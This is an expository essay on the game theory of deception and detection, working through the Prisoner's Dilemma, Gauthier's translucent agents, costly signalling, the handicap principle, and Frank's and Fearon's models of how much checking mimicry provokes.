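# Deception and detection among advanced agents, and why claims of mutual transparency are hard to verify

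## Why agents gain from being seen through, and which signals a deceiver can copy

When agents such as people, animals, firms or computer programs deal with one another, they most need to know whether the other side will keep its part of a bargain. They often cannot observe this, so they have to infer it from things they can observe. A deceiver exploits that inference by showing the signs of trustworthiness without being trustworthy, and the agents around it respond by examining it more closely. Economists and biologists began to model this contest in the 1970s. Philosophers took it up as a problem about morality and rational choice, and computer scientists later added models of agents that can read each other's source code.

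One proposed solution is mutual transparency, in which each agent shows the others its real decision procedure before anyone acts, so that nobody has to guess. But a deceiver can claim to have done this as easily as an honest agent can.

An agent's *type* is the hidden fact about it that others want to know, which here is whether it will cooperate when trusted. A *signal* is anything others can observe and use to infer the agent's type. A *mimic* sends the signals of a trustworthy type to exploit those who trust it. *Transparency* is how well others can know an agent's real decision procedure before they act.

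### The game and its payoffs

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of a bargain that both sides are tempted to break. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a less dramatic version. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand over a cap or keep it.

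Suppose each values their own cap at 2 and the other's cap at 4. If they swap, each ends with 4. If both keep their caps, each has 2. If Rose hands hers over and Bill keeps his, Bill has both caps, worth 6, and Rose has nothing. In the one-shot version, they choose once, at the same time, and never meet again. The table gives Bill's payoff first and Rose's second. Handing over the cap is cooperating, and keeping it is defecting.

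| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Bill defects** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 6 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If Rose defects, he gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Bill does better by defecting either way, and so does Rose. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, and it gives each player 2, though each would get 4 if both cooperated.

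Any four payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma if the temptation to exploit (T, here 6) is higher than the reward for mutual cooperation (R, 4), which is higher than the punishment for mutual defection (P, 2), which is higher than the sucker's payoff (S, 0). With these numbers, an agent that cooperates always lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises the other side's by 4. An agent's payoff is therefore 2, minus 2 if it cooperates, plus 4 if the other side cooperates.

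According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player only has to know its own payoffs to conclude that it should defect. Learning that Rose is kind doesn't change Bill's best move if she will do the same thing whatever sort of person he is. But his best move may change if what she does depends on what she can see in him.

### Gauthier's translucent agents

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on that dependence in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* takes whichever action has the highest payoff for it at the moment of choice, so it always defects in the one-shot game. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with agents it believes are also constrained maximizers and defects against the rest. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would get 4 with each other, and straightforward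 maximizers would get 2 with anyone. An agent would then gain from being seen through if it were a constrained maximizer.

Nobody thinks people are that transparent, and Gauthier claimed only that they are *translucent*, meaning that others can read their dispositions with some accuracy, though imperfectly. We can work out how much accuracy the argument needs in the cap game. Let *r* be the share of constrained agents in the population, *a* the chance that a constrained agent recognises another, and *b* the chance that it mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a constrained agent.

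- A constrained agent averages 2 + 2*ra* − 2(1 − *r*)*b*. With its own kind it gives with chance *a*, at a cost of 2, and receives with the same chance, for a gain of 4. With a straightforward maximizer it sometimes gives by mistake and gets nothing back.
- A straightforward maximizer averages 2 + 4*rb*. It never gives, and it receives only when a constrained agent misreads it.

The constrained agent does better when *a*/*b* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*, where *a* is how often constrained agents recognise each other, *b* is how often they fall for a deceiver, and *r* is the constrained share of the population. If half the population is constrained, the ratio must exceed three. If a tenth is, it must exceed eleven. Even where nearly everyone is constrained, it must exceed two, so an exploiter still does better if it passes for constrained more than half as often as a constrained agent does.

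Sugden reads the book the same way in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. Gauthier shows only that constraint benefits an agent if agents can read one another accurately enough and enough of them are already constrained. He then speculates informally about how translucent people are and how many of them are constrained. Because the result depends on those two quantities, his argument relies heavily on this speculation.

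Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, repaired one gap in the model by allowing for constrained agents who exploit each other by accident, when only one of them recognises the other. The sums above already include that case. Franssen still objected that the argument fits only a single chooser who enters a population of rule-followers. That objection seems right about the formula, which treats *r* as given, because in a population of choosers every agent makes the same calculation and *r* changes.

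Faked constraint is a more serious problem for the hope that readability will make agents honest. Constraint may beat open defection, but appearing constrained without being so beats both. In a population of constrained agents who recognise each other without fail, a perfect mimic gets 6 from every encounter, while the honest agents get 4. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, recalls putting this to Gauthier, who replied that people are too translucent to succeed at it because they would sometimes fail to hide their intentions while negotiating. That reply is an empirical claim about how well agents deceive, and it could be true of only some kinds of agent.

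Parfit also doubted that the disposition has to last. At most, he argued, Gauthier shows that trustworthiness serves an agent while it is negotiating. If the agent could break a promise secretly and swiftly, it would do best to be trustworthy during the talks and then stop, if only for long enough to break its word. The point is clearest when the two sides move in turn, as with David Hume's two farmers, whose corn ripens a day apart. Once the first farmer has been helped with his harvest, he gains nothing more from being the sort of person who repays help. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, argues that in this case the reasons for acquiring the disposition are also reasons for dropping it once it has won the other side's cooperation. Gauthier denied that his agents were doing this, writing that "constrained maximization is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise."

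MacIntosh finds two accounts of the disposition in Gauthier's text. It could be a fixed mechanism, like a reflex or a conditioned habit, that makes the agent cooperate whatever it wants when the time comes. Or it could be a change in what the agent wants, so that it now prefers cooperating with agents like itself to exploiting them. MacIntosh cares about the difference because cooperation is hardly voluntary if a mechanism produces it, and hardly a constraint if the agent prefers it. The difference also matters for detection. An agent that sincerely means to cooperate today, but is free to revise itself tomorrow, would pass any inspection of its present intentions. The other side needs to know what the agent will do later, including whether it can change its mind.

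### Talk, pooling and separation

The obvious way for an agent to reveal its intentions is to announce them. Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Such messages can still be useful. Sugden retells a problem of Gauthier's, set in 1910, in which one friend is travelling to London by train to meet another. Two trains arrive at five past twelve, at different stations, and neither friend minds which station they meet at. In the story it is too late for them to get in touch, but a single telegram sent earlier would have settled the matter, because the traveller has no reason to name the wrong station.

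Bill and Rose are not in that position. An honest Bill and a deceitful Bill both want Rose to believe "I will hand over my cap." Both send the message, so she learns nothing from hearing it. A stable pattern in which all types send the same signal is a *pooling equilibrium*. One in which different types send different signals, so that the signal reveals the type, is a *separating equilibrium*.

The standard account of how separation comes about is from economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, restated the premise to say that employers cannot see differences in ability when they hire, or even soon afterward. *Signaling to Experts* sets out the textbook form of the model before extending it to employers who can partly judge applicants for themselves. In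 the textbook form, education is pure waste because it teaches nothing useful, but it still works as a signal because it costs the less productive workers more.

Suppose employers pay 2 more to anyone they believe is able, and the effort of earning a degree is equivalent to losing 1 in pay for an able applicant and 3 for a less able one. The able applicant gains 1 by getting the degree, while the less able one would lose 1 and so doesn't get it. Employers find that applicants with degrees are able, so they keep paying extra for degrees. In general, a signal separates honest senders from mimics when the benefit of being believed exceeds the burden of sending the signal for honest senders but falls short of it for mimics.

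### Why intentions are harder to signal than abilities

In the job market, both kinds of applicant want the higher wage equally, since it is worth 2 to each. The signal is also harder to produce for applicants who lack the quality it is supposed to show. Neither condition holds when an agent is signaling that it will keep its word.

In this game, being trusted is worth twice as much to a deceiver as to an honest agent. Without trust, either one ends up in mutual defection and gets 2. If the other side trusts an honest agent, both cooperate and the honest agent gets 4, a gain of 2. A trusted deceiver exploits the other side and gets 6, a gain of 4.

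A deceiver may be as strong, rich and clever as an honest agent, and differ only in what it will do later. An oath, a uniform, a gift or an evening of friendly conversation is then equally hard for both to produce. The table shows which of them would send a signal that won the other side's trust at each cost, when the cost is the same for both.

| Cost of the signal, equal for both | Honest agent (trust worth 2) | Deceiver (trust worth 4) |
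|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Sends it | Sends it |
| Between 2 and 4 | Does not send it | Sends it |
| Above 4 | Does not send it | Does not send it |

In every row where the honest agent sends the signal, the deceiver sends it too. Making the signal harder to send, the natural response to mimicry, makes honest agents stop sending it before deceivers do. In the middle band only deceivers send it, so anyone who understood the game would treat the signal as a warning, and then nobody would send it.

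The result holds in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because T is greater than R by definition. Being trusted raises a deceiver's payoff by T − P and an honest agent's by R − P. A signal of good intentions therefore has to lower the deceiver's payoff by at least T − R more than it lowers the honest agent's. That difference, here 2, is what the deceiver gains by exploiting instead of cooperating.

MacIntosh's second reading of Gauthier provides an exception. Suppose that honest agents have changed what they want, and get an extra satisfaction *g* from cooperating with each other. Trust is now worth 2 + *g* to them, and they prefer cooperating to exploiting when 4 + *g* is greater than 6, that is, when *g* is greater than 2. Trust is then worth more to them than the 4 it is worth to a deceiver, so a signal that costs both the same can separate them. If *g* is 3, a signal that costs 4.5 will do. But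 the honest agents then give up 4.5 to win trust that brings them 2 in material terms, and end up poorer than if they had never dealt with anyone. Although people may well do this for a friend, such agents would dwindle in any population where material success decides who survives.

Repeated dealings look like a second exception. The legal scholar Eric Posner explained many social norms as signals that a person plans to keep cooperating, and Druzin's *Law, Selfishness, and Signals* illustrates his reasoning with an example. Someone can gain one dollar by cheating a partner at the end of the first day, or 100 dollars by cooperating for a week. An act that costs seven dollars at the start makes sense only for a person who plans to stay the week. The act costs everyone the same, but it still separates cooperators from cheats because being trusted is worth more to cooperators. If it became cheap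 enough, cheats would do it too, and it would no longer tell the two apart. Posner thought that wearing a tie on a hot day, keeping a lawn green and voting all work this way.

We can check how far this goes by supposing that the two sides in the cap game meet *n* times. A deceiver who defects at the first meeting, and whom nobody trusts after that, gains 4 from trust. An honest agent gains 2 at every meeting, or 2*n* in total. From three meetings on, a signal that takes the same amount from each agent, somewhere between 4 and 2*n*, keeps the hasty deceiver out. But a patient deceiver can cooperate until the last meeting and defect then. It gains 2*n* + 2, always 2 more than the honest agent, so it will accept any loss that the honest agent will accept to send the signal. The signal therefore sorts agents by patience, which is also what norms reveal in Posner's theory. He describes it as a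 low discount rate, meaning that the person gives future gains nearly the weight of present ones. A patient partner is safe only while there is always more business to come, or while it cannot tell which deal will be the last.

### Costs that fall on the deceiver

A signal separates agents who mean to cooperate from those who do not if sending it requires little sacrifice from the first group and a large one from the second. A record of passing up chances to defect partly meets this condition. An honest agent gives up nothing to build the record, because it was going to cooperate anyway, while a deceiver gives up 2 in payoff each time it passes up a chance.

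But a deceiver who knows that others are watching will give up those 2 units if doing so protects a large enough gain later. Suppose it can gain the 2 units by defecting now, but will lose a later deal worth 4 if anyone sees it defect. It defects only if it puts the chance of being seen below one half. If the later deal is worth 40, it defects only if it puts that chance below one in twenty. So the more a deceiver stands to gain later, the better it will behave when little is at stake, and the less others can infer from a record of honesty in small matters about what an agent will do when the stakes are high.

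Good behaviour is much better evidence when the agent believed nobody could see it. Druzin asks why a tourist leaves a tip, unseen, at a restaurant she will never return to. Whatever the answer, a friend who happened to notice would learn something about her, but would learn less if the tourist knew the friend was looking.

Penalties work more directly. Suppose both agents post a bond of 10, which they forfeit if they defect and someone proves it. A deceiver that has won trust then gets 4 for cooperating, or 6 minus its expected loss for defecting, so it cooperates if the chance of proof is above one fifth, and it hardly matters whether it is honest. An honest agent loses its bond only if the court makes a mistake. If that happens more than one time in five, its expected loss exceeds the 2 that trust is worth, and it too stays away. The bond therefore works only if someone can reliably establish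 afterwards what happened. Nobody can do this in Parfit's case of secret and swift promise-breaking, so no affordable bond will deter it.

The remaining possibility is a signal that the wrong type cannot produce at all, which biologists call an *index*. An animal that claws the bark of a tree as high as it can reach shows its size, because a smaller animal cannot reach that high. Indices of ability are common because the ability itself produces them. There are fewer candidates for indices of intention. A blush is one, and the economist Robert Frank built a model of conscience on involuntary signs of that kind. An agent's own program is another, if others can read it and be sure that it is the program controlling the agent. Either one works only until some deceiver learns to produce it.

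### The handicap principle and its critics

Cost alone does not make a signal honest. The table of equal costs shows that honest agents cannot always outdo mimics by wasting enough. The best-known source of the popular view that cost is sufficient is the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi, who proposed the *handicap principle* in 1975 to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail. The tail makes survival harder, so a male who survives with a long one has proven his quality, and a female who prefers long tails gets a better mate. Zahavi later extended the principle to all signalling: "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

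*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces how the idea became textbook biology and argues that it was wrong from the start. Early attempts to model Zahavi's first version mathematically failed. Choosy females' offspring inherited the handicap along with the quality, and any advantage the females gained soon disappeared. Limiting the handicap to sons did not fix the model. Richard Dawkins pointed out that if selection favoured handicaps as such, it should produce males with one leg and one eye.

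Opinion turned in 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which honest signalling of male quality does evolve, and presented it as a vindication of Zahavi. Penn and Számadó's central claim is that the model instead vindicated a second hypothesis, which Zahavi put forward in 1977 and other biologists then conflated with his first. In Grafen's model, each extra bit of display reduces a low-quality male's survival or reproduction more than a high-quality male's. Each male displays as much as is worthwhile given his condition, so better males display more. Every male's display is efficient rather than wasteful, and the displays differ because the males face different trade-offs.

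They add that, according to later theoretical work, the costs that honest signallers actually bear are neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty, and that a difference in benefits can keep signals honest just as a difference in costs can. The examples above show this. A cost of 3 that falls equally on honest agents and deceivers is wasted and does not separate them, while a bond that honest agents never forfeit works at no cost to them. Even in the job market example, where education is assumed to be waste, the signal does not depend on that waste. If the degree were effortless for able applicants and still cost the others 3, it would inform the employer just as well, and nobody would bear any cost.

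Penn and Számadó see no theoretical or empirical support for the handicap principle and want biologists to abandon it. Much of the dispute is about which idea to call the handicap principle, and a defender could keep the word "handicap" for Grafen's model without getting any of the biology wrong. But their argument about what keeps signals honest looks sound, and it agrees with Spence's condition, which concerns differences in cost between signallers.

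Signals can also be partly honest. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated the Sir Philip Sidney game, biologist John Maynard Smith's model in which one animal decides whether to give up something valuable to another that may or may not badly need it. Signalling in this game can be fully honest when it greatly reduces the signaller's chance of survival. The game also has a *hybrid equilibrium*, in which the needy always signal, the others sometimes do, and the donor responds only some of the time. When both outcomes were possible, simulated evolution was far more likely to reach the hybrid.

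The cap game also has a hybrid equilibrium when the signal fails Spence's condition. Suppose sending the signal lowers an honest agent's payoff by 0.5 and a deceiver's by 2, which is half of what a deceiver gains from being trusted. Of twelve agents, three are honest and nine are deceivers. All three honest agents send the signal, and so do three of the deceivers. An honest receiver who trusts a sender gets 4 half the time and 0 half the time, for an average of 2. Refusing also brings 2, so the receiver loses nothing by trusting half of the senders. At that rate, a deceiver expects to gain 2 from signalling, exactly what it loses by sending the signal, while an honest agent expects to gain 1 and loses only 0.5. Nobody gains by acting differently. The signal screens out six of the nine deceivers, but half of the remaining candidates are still deceivers. A receiver who could tell them from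 the honest senders would average 3 per sender instead of 2, so a closer inspection that distinguished them would be worth up to 1 per sender.

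## How much checking mimicry provokes

An agent will inspect others more closely only if it expects to meet enough deceivers to justify the effort, and deception benefits an agent only while inspections are rare or easy to pass. The amounts of checking and mimicry therefore depend on each other, so game theorists solve for both at once.

### Paying to look closer

Frank (1987) asked in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* whether a purely self-interested person would choose to have a conscience. A blush may give away a lie, which hurts the liar at the time, but others will trust a known blusher in deals where they would not risk trusting a stranger. In his model, cooperators are honest by temperament, defectors imitate them, and cooperators can give up some of their payoff to scrutinise possible partners before choosing one.

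We can run the model with the cap game's payoffs: 4 each if both sides cooperate, 2 each if both defect, and 6 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Let *h* be the share of cooperators in the population. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank imagines defectors born with a letter D on their foreheads. They could deal only with one another, and would die out. If no amount of scrutiny could tell the two types apart, partners would meet at random. Cooperators would average 4*h* and defectors 2 + 4*h*, so the cooperators would die out.

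Now suppose that a cooperator who checks always finds another cooperator to deal with, but that checking lowers the payoff by 1. A cooperator who checks gets 4 − 1 = 3. One who trusts whoever comes along averages 4*h*, where *h* is the share of cooperators in the population, and this is more than 3 when *h* is above 0.75. Above that level nobody checks, and mimics multiply. Below it, cooperators check and deal only with each other, so the mimics get 2 from one another and their numbers fall. The population therefore hovers around three cooperators to every mimic.

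At that point a mimic averages 5 when cooperators trust and 2 when they check. If they check about two thirds of the time, it averages 3, the same as a cooperator. If a mimic got 10 instead of 6 for exploiting someone, it would average 8 when cooperators trust, and they would have to check five sixths of the time to hold its average to 3. But mimics would still be a quarter of the population, because cooperators decide whether to check by comparing 3 with 4*h*, and neither figure depends on what a mimic gains by exploiting someone.

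The share of mimics in the population rises with the payoff a cooperator gives up to check a partner. The share equals that amount divided by 4, the payoff a cooperator loses by dealing with a mimic instead of another cooperator. When checking takes 0.4 from the payoff, a tenth of the population are mimics, and when it takes just under 2, nearly half are. Above 2, cooperators who check end up with less than mimics get from one another, and cooperation collapses.

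*Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), a review of the book in which Frank developed the argument, explains why neither honest people nor cheats should disappear. Where everyone is honest, nobody monitors and cheats thrive. Where nearly everyone cheats, the few honest people search hard for each other and benefit when they succeed. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces their payoff, and the calculations above subtract a flat 1 however rare cooperators are. Suppose instead that a cooperator loses 0.64 for each candidate it examines and keeps looking until it finds another cooperator, which takes 1/*h* candidates on average. A mostly honest population then settles at one mimic in five. But if cooperators ever fall below 32 percent, they lose more than 2 to the search and the mimics do better, so a few honest newcomers could not establish themselves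 among cheats.

Collins also doubts that emotions are as hard to fake as Frank's argument requires, since many psychopaths manage to appear trustworthy. Cheats may be rare because they lose later opportunities once people find them out. If so, reputation explains much of the rarity that Frank attributes to scrutiny.

### Choosing whether to mimic

In *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, Fearon (2013) treats mimicry as a choice. His examples include a teenager buying alcohol with a fake driver's licence, a taxpayer understating her income, and a Tutsi trying to pass as a Hutu during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, so mimicry is not always wrong.

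A detector, which Fearon calls the government, meets people who claim to have some valuable property. Part of the population has it and claims it at no cost. The others are potential mimics, who can either admit the truth and get 0 or imitate the genuine claimants at an effort cost *e*, which differs from person to person. The detector hears the claim and decides whether to pay *d* to check it. A check always clears a genuine claimant and clears a mimic with probability *p*. A mimic who passes, with or without a check, gains *v*, and the detector loses *l*. A mimic who fails a check pays a penalty *c*.

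| | Detector checks | Detector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Mimic's payoff** | *pv* − (1 − *p*)*c* − *e* | *v* − *e* |
| **Detector's payoff from a mimic** | −*pl* − *d* | −*l* |
| **Detector's payoff from a genuine claimant** | −*d* | 0 |

Here the genuine claimants do nothing to distinguish themselves, and the detector has to find the mimics. In Spence's job market, by contrast, honest applicants distinguished themselves, and employers could not usefully investigate.

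Let *m* be the share of mimics among claimants. If the detector doesn't check, it loses an average of *ml* per claimant. If it checks, it loses *d* on the check itself and an average of *mpl* to mimics who get through. Checking is therefore better when *m* is greater than *d*/(*l*(1 − *p*)). That threshold is low when checks take few resources and are accurate, or when a missed mimic does a lot of damage.

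Fearon illustrates the model with *v* = 1, *c* = 5, *p* = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2. Potential mimics are 40 percent of the population, and the effort mimicry takes them is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If checks miss half the mimics, a threshold of 0.2 means a missed mimic is ten times as bad for the checker as running a check, so we can set *d*, the burden of a check, at 1 and *l*, the loss from a missed mimic, at 10.

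A population of 1,000 has 600 genuine claimants and 400 potential mimics. If the detector never checked, all 400 would gain by mimicking. Mimics would then be 40 percent of claimants, twice the threshold, and the detector would gain by starting to check. If it always checked, a mimic would have an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 5, an average loss of 2 before counting the effort of mimicking. Nobody would try, and every check would be a waste. The detector must therefore end up checking only some claimants.

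The detector is willing to check some claimants and not others only when mimics are exactly 20 percent of claimants, because only then is it equally well off checking or not checking. Alongside 600 genuine claimants, that takes 150 mimics, or 37.5 percent of the 400 potential mimics. These are the people for whom the effort of mimicking amounts to a loss of less than 0.375. Someone for whom that loss is exactly 0.375 must expect a gain of 0.375 before effort, or more or fewer people would mimic. A check lowers a mimic's expected gain by 3, since half the time it turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 5. The detector must therefore check a fraction *g* of claimants such that 1 − 3*g* = 0.375, which makes *g* about 21 percent.

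That comes to 156 checks, of which 125 inconvenience honest people and 31 fall on mimics. About 16 of the mimics checked are caught. The other 134 mimics are not, so roughly 90 percent of attempts succeed.

### Whose stakes decide how many people mimic

The next table changes one or two of these numbers at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Potential mimics who try | Claimants the detector checks | Attempts that succeed |
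|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 21% | 90% |
| Detector's loss doubled | 17% | 28% | 86% |
| Mimic's prize doubled | 37.5% | 46% | 77% |
| Both doubled | 17% | 52% | 74% |
| Mimic's penalty doubled | 37.5% | 11% | 94% |

If a missed mimic does twice the damage, the detector's threshold drops from 20 to 10 percent, and attempts have to fall by more than half before it will leave anyone unchecked. Doubling the prize tempts more people at first, but the detector responds with more checks until only the same 150 still try. Doubling the penalty doesn't reduce attempts, because the detector then checks less and catches mimics less often.

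These results depend on the detector being able to change how often it checks. If it always checked 21 percent of claimants, doubling the penalty would deter everyone, and doubling the prize would tempt all 400. A harsher penalty therefore deters mimicry, as people usually expect, in the short run or where something else fixes the rate of checking.

Game theorists call such contests *inspection games*. In the simplest version, one side can break a rule and gain *v* if nobody inspects, or lose *c* if someone does. Inspections never fail, but each one lowers the inspector's payoff by *d*, while a missed violation lowers it by *l*. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because the other would take advantage of it. In equilibrium, the rule-breaker violates with probability *d*/*l* and the inspector inspects with probability *v*/(*v* + *c*), so each side's payoffs determine how often the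 other side acts. Fearon compares this to bluffing in poker, and his model adds unequal effort costs, fallible checks and honest people among whom the mimics can hide. In Frank's model, mimics make up a quarter of the population, which is again *d*/*l*, because scrutiny lowers a cooperator's payoff by 1 and dealing with a mimic lowers it by 4.

Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, draw a different conclusion about stakes. They credit Frank with arguing that more investment in scrutiny will evolve when cheats do more harm, and suggest that investment in manipulation should likewise grow with the gains from cheating. Because exploitation has a higher payoff than cooperation in any Prisoner's Dilemma, they think deceivers might gain the advantage. This is compatible with the table because they are discussing how skilled each side becomes,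 while in Fearon's model skill is fixed and the two sides choose only how often to mimic and how often to check.

Tax enforcement fits the equilibrium poorly. Lying on a tax return takes almost no effort, so the model predicts that the authorities will audit about *v*/(*v* + *c*) of returns, where *v* is the gain from cheating successfully and *c* is the loss from getting caught. Fearon puts the American rate at about one in 130, which would make sense only if taxpayers thought getting caught was about 130 times as bad as successful cheating was good. He also recalls reading that extra audits bring in far more than they cost, so an agency weighing revenue against expense would have done more of them. He attributes the low rate to Congress, which doesn't want many audits because voters dislike them. Political drawbacks for people other than the checkers can therefore also limit checking.

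### When the detector checks nobody, or everybody

The detector checks claimants only if more than 200 of the 1,000 people lack the property and are therefore potential mimics. If only 100 lacked it, all of them could mimic and still be only 10 percent of claimants, half the threshold, so all 100 would pass. Above 200, the number of actual mimics falls as the group of potential mimics grows, because fewer genuine claimants are left to hide among. There are 150 mimics when the group numbers 400 and 100 when it numbers 600, the same as when it numbers 100. The share of claimants the detector checks rises from 21 percent when the group numbers 400 to 28 percent when it numbers 600. Fearon lists as a result that checking falls as the group grows, but his formula gives the opposite.

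Fearon suggests that questioning random Catholics to find IRA members in Northern Ireland was not worthwhile, because interrogation would probably not expose an operative, and it cost money and did political damage. It might have been worthwhile in neighbourhoods where the authorities suspected many operatives.

Checking can also stop because of the quality of the imitation. The table below again assumes 400 potential mimics and varies only the chance that a mimic passes a check.

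| Chance of getting through a check | Potential mimics who try | Claimants the detector checks | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 14% | 86% |
| 25% | 23% | 17% | 87% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 21% | 90% |
| 60% | 50% | 21% | 92% |
| 70% | 75% | 14% | 96% |
| Above 75% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

As mimics improve, each check deters them less, so at first the detector checks more often. It checks the most when mimics pass a little over half of their checks. Beyond that point it checks less, because most checks on mimics fail and checking is worthwhile only if a larger share of agents are mimics. Above 75 percent, it stops checking. Fearon lists checking as rising with the mimic's chance of passing, but in his example this is true only up to the peak. Better deception can therefore make the existing test not worth using, even though it makes a better test more valuable.

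At the other extreme, the detector checks everyone if enough people would attempt mimicry even when they know they will be checked. With the original numbers, nobody would. But if the penalty were close to zero, a mimic who was certain to be checked could expect to gain about 0.5, so half of the 400 would try. Mimics would then be 200 of 800 claimants, or 25 percent. The detector would check every claimant, and half of the mimics would get through. Because the detector cannot check more than everyone, a larger prize does bring more attempts in this case.

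The effect of higher stakes on mimicry is hard to predict. If the mimic's prize and the detector's loss grow together, mimicry rises while the detector isn't checking, falls while it checks some people, and may rise again once it checks everyone. Fearon concludes that researchers may find no simple relationship between stakes and mimicry in real data.

Fearon applies the model to genocide, where a victim who will probably die anyway loses little by trying to pass. Even so, the political scientist David Laitin found evidence that few Tutsis tried to pass as Hutus in Rwanda. Villagers knew one another, and identity cards recorded ethnicity, so the chance of getting through a roadblock was extremely small. The killers were also determined not to miss anyone. Under those conditions the model predicts many checks and few attempts. Fearon warns that little is known about how many people tried.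 The identity cards and the neighbours could also explain the small number without the model, so the case is weak support for its claims about stakes.

### Reaching the balance by trial and error

Fearon also simulated what happens if both sides react to experience, since clerks and teenagers do not solve equations. In each period, the detector estimates the share of mimics from those it caught in the last period, and changes its rate of checking in proportion to the gap between that estimate and the threshold. Potential mimics learn how often the detector checked in the last period, and attempt mimicry if it would have been worthwhile at that rate. That assumption is plausible for teenagers at a large school, who hear how many of their classmates have fake IDs and how often the cards work.

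Suppose the detector starts by checking half of all claimants, which deters everyone. It finds no mimics, so their share is 20 percentage points below its threshold. If it lowers its rate of checking by a fifth of that gap, the rate falls by 4 points per period. Once the rate is below a third, the people who find mimicry easiest begin to try it, and the two sides soon settle at the equilibrium.

If the detector corrects by one and a half times the gap, it cuts the checking rate by 30 points each period and checks nobody after two periods. In the next period all 400 potential mimics try, and two periods later the detector is checking about 60 percent of claimants. Fearon's simulations show the same contrast between smooth convergence and overshooting, and he notes that a detector that reacts even more strongly can bounce between checking everyone and checking no one. A real detector that stopped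 checking would also no longer have any catches from which to estimate the number of mimics.

### Why a promise to check everyone needs commitment

The detector loses more in equilibrium than it would by checking everyone. If it loses 1 for each check and 10 for each missed mimic, its equilibrium losses are 156 from checks and 1,344 from mimics who pass, for a total of 1,500. If it checked everyone, nobody would mimic, and it would lose only 600, from checking the genuine claimants.

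But the detector cannot get this result just by announcing that it will check. Once potential mimics believe the announcement and stop mimicking, every check lowers the detector's payoff by 1 and finds nobody, so the detector would rather not check. Potential mimics can work this out, so they will refrain from mimicking only if something forces the detector to keep checking after the checks have stopped finding anyone.

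Governments can commit to checking through laws and budgets, as when Congress funds airport security and requires it to screen every passenger. This is harder for a liquor store owner, who risks losing the licence but relies on a clerk who may find it awkward to ask for ID. Fearon suggests that a "We Check Everyone" policy helps in two ways: it requires the clerk to ask, and it makes the request less insulting because it no longer implies that the customer looks dishonest.

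He shows that if the commitment takes no resources to set up, the detector gains from the commitment whenever it would otherwise check only some claimants. The detector gains nothing if it would check everyone anyway, and it loses if checking was not worthwhile to begin with.

Fearon analyses only a promise to check everyone, though he mentions that the detector could commit to any rate. In his example, committing to check one claimant in three is enough to keep all 400 mimics away, because even a mimic that can pose without effort expects to gain nothing. The detector then spends only 200. A one-in-three rate is not much higher than the 21 percent it checks without a commitment, but without one it would check less as soon as mimics became rare.

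### Misses that leave no trace

So far the detector has known how often mimics get through its checks. Fearon calls this possibly the strongest assumption in his account of how the two sides adjust. In the example, the detector catches 10 percent of the people it checks and concludes that 20 percent are mimics, because it knows that it misses half of them. But in most settings a successful mimic leaves no trace, so the detector can't count its misses. It would also catch 10 percent if 10 percent of claimants were mimics and its checks never failed, or if half of them were mimics and its checks missed four out of five.

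Fearon thinks detectors are likely to overrate themselves, because people tend not to think about failures they never hear of. Suppose this detector believes its checks catch 90 percent of mimics, when they really catch half. If it aims to keep mimics at 20 percent of claimants, it will be satisfied when it catches 18 percent of those it checks, since 18 is 90 percent of 20. But because its checks miss half the mimics, 36 percent of claimants are mimics at that point. About 84 percent of potential mimics are trying, and the detector is checking only 5 percent of claimants.

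Mimics in a close-knit group may learn the detector's miss rate even when the detector can't, because they can tell each other who tried and who got through. But where potential mimics are isolated and the penalties are severe, few may try, so others who would probably have succeeded never learn how easy it is. Fearon suspects that everyday life offers many chances for successful mimicry that people don't take.

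The detector can choose a sensible rate of checking without knowing its miss rate, if it knows how much it loses when it misses a mimic. In the overconfident case, 18 percent of its checks catch a mimic and each catch saves 10, so an average check saves 1.8 and uses 1. That is a reason to check more, whatever the detector believes about its accuracy. If it kept checking more until the average check saved only as much as it used, it would stop when 10 percent of checks caught a mimic, which is the original equilibrium. Its mistake was to aim for a particular share of mimics, which it could not measure.

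But the detector can't work out from the value of its catches how many mimics are still getting through, or whether a better test would be worth getting. If it catches nobody, there may be no mimics or they may all be getting through, and a detector that followed the rule would stop checking in both cases. The store owner could learn more by sending in teenagers with fake cards to see how often the clerk misses them, though the store's real underage customers may have better ones.

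## What happens when the ability to deceive evolves

Fearon's model holds each side's skill fixed. But skill and preferences can both change over generations, or as people imitate whoever is doing well. Economists began by studying changes in preferences, in a simple case where agents see each other's preferences without error.

### Preferences that others can see

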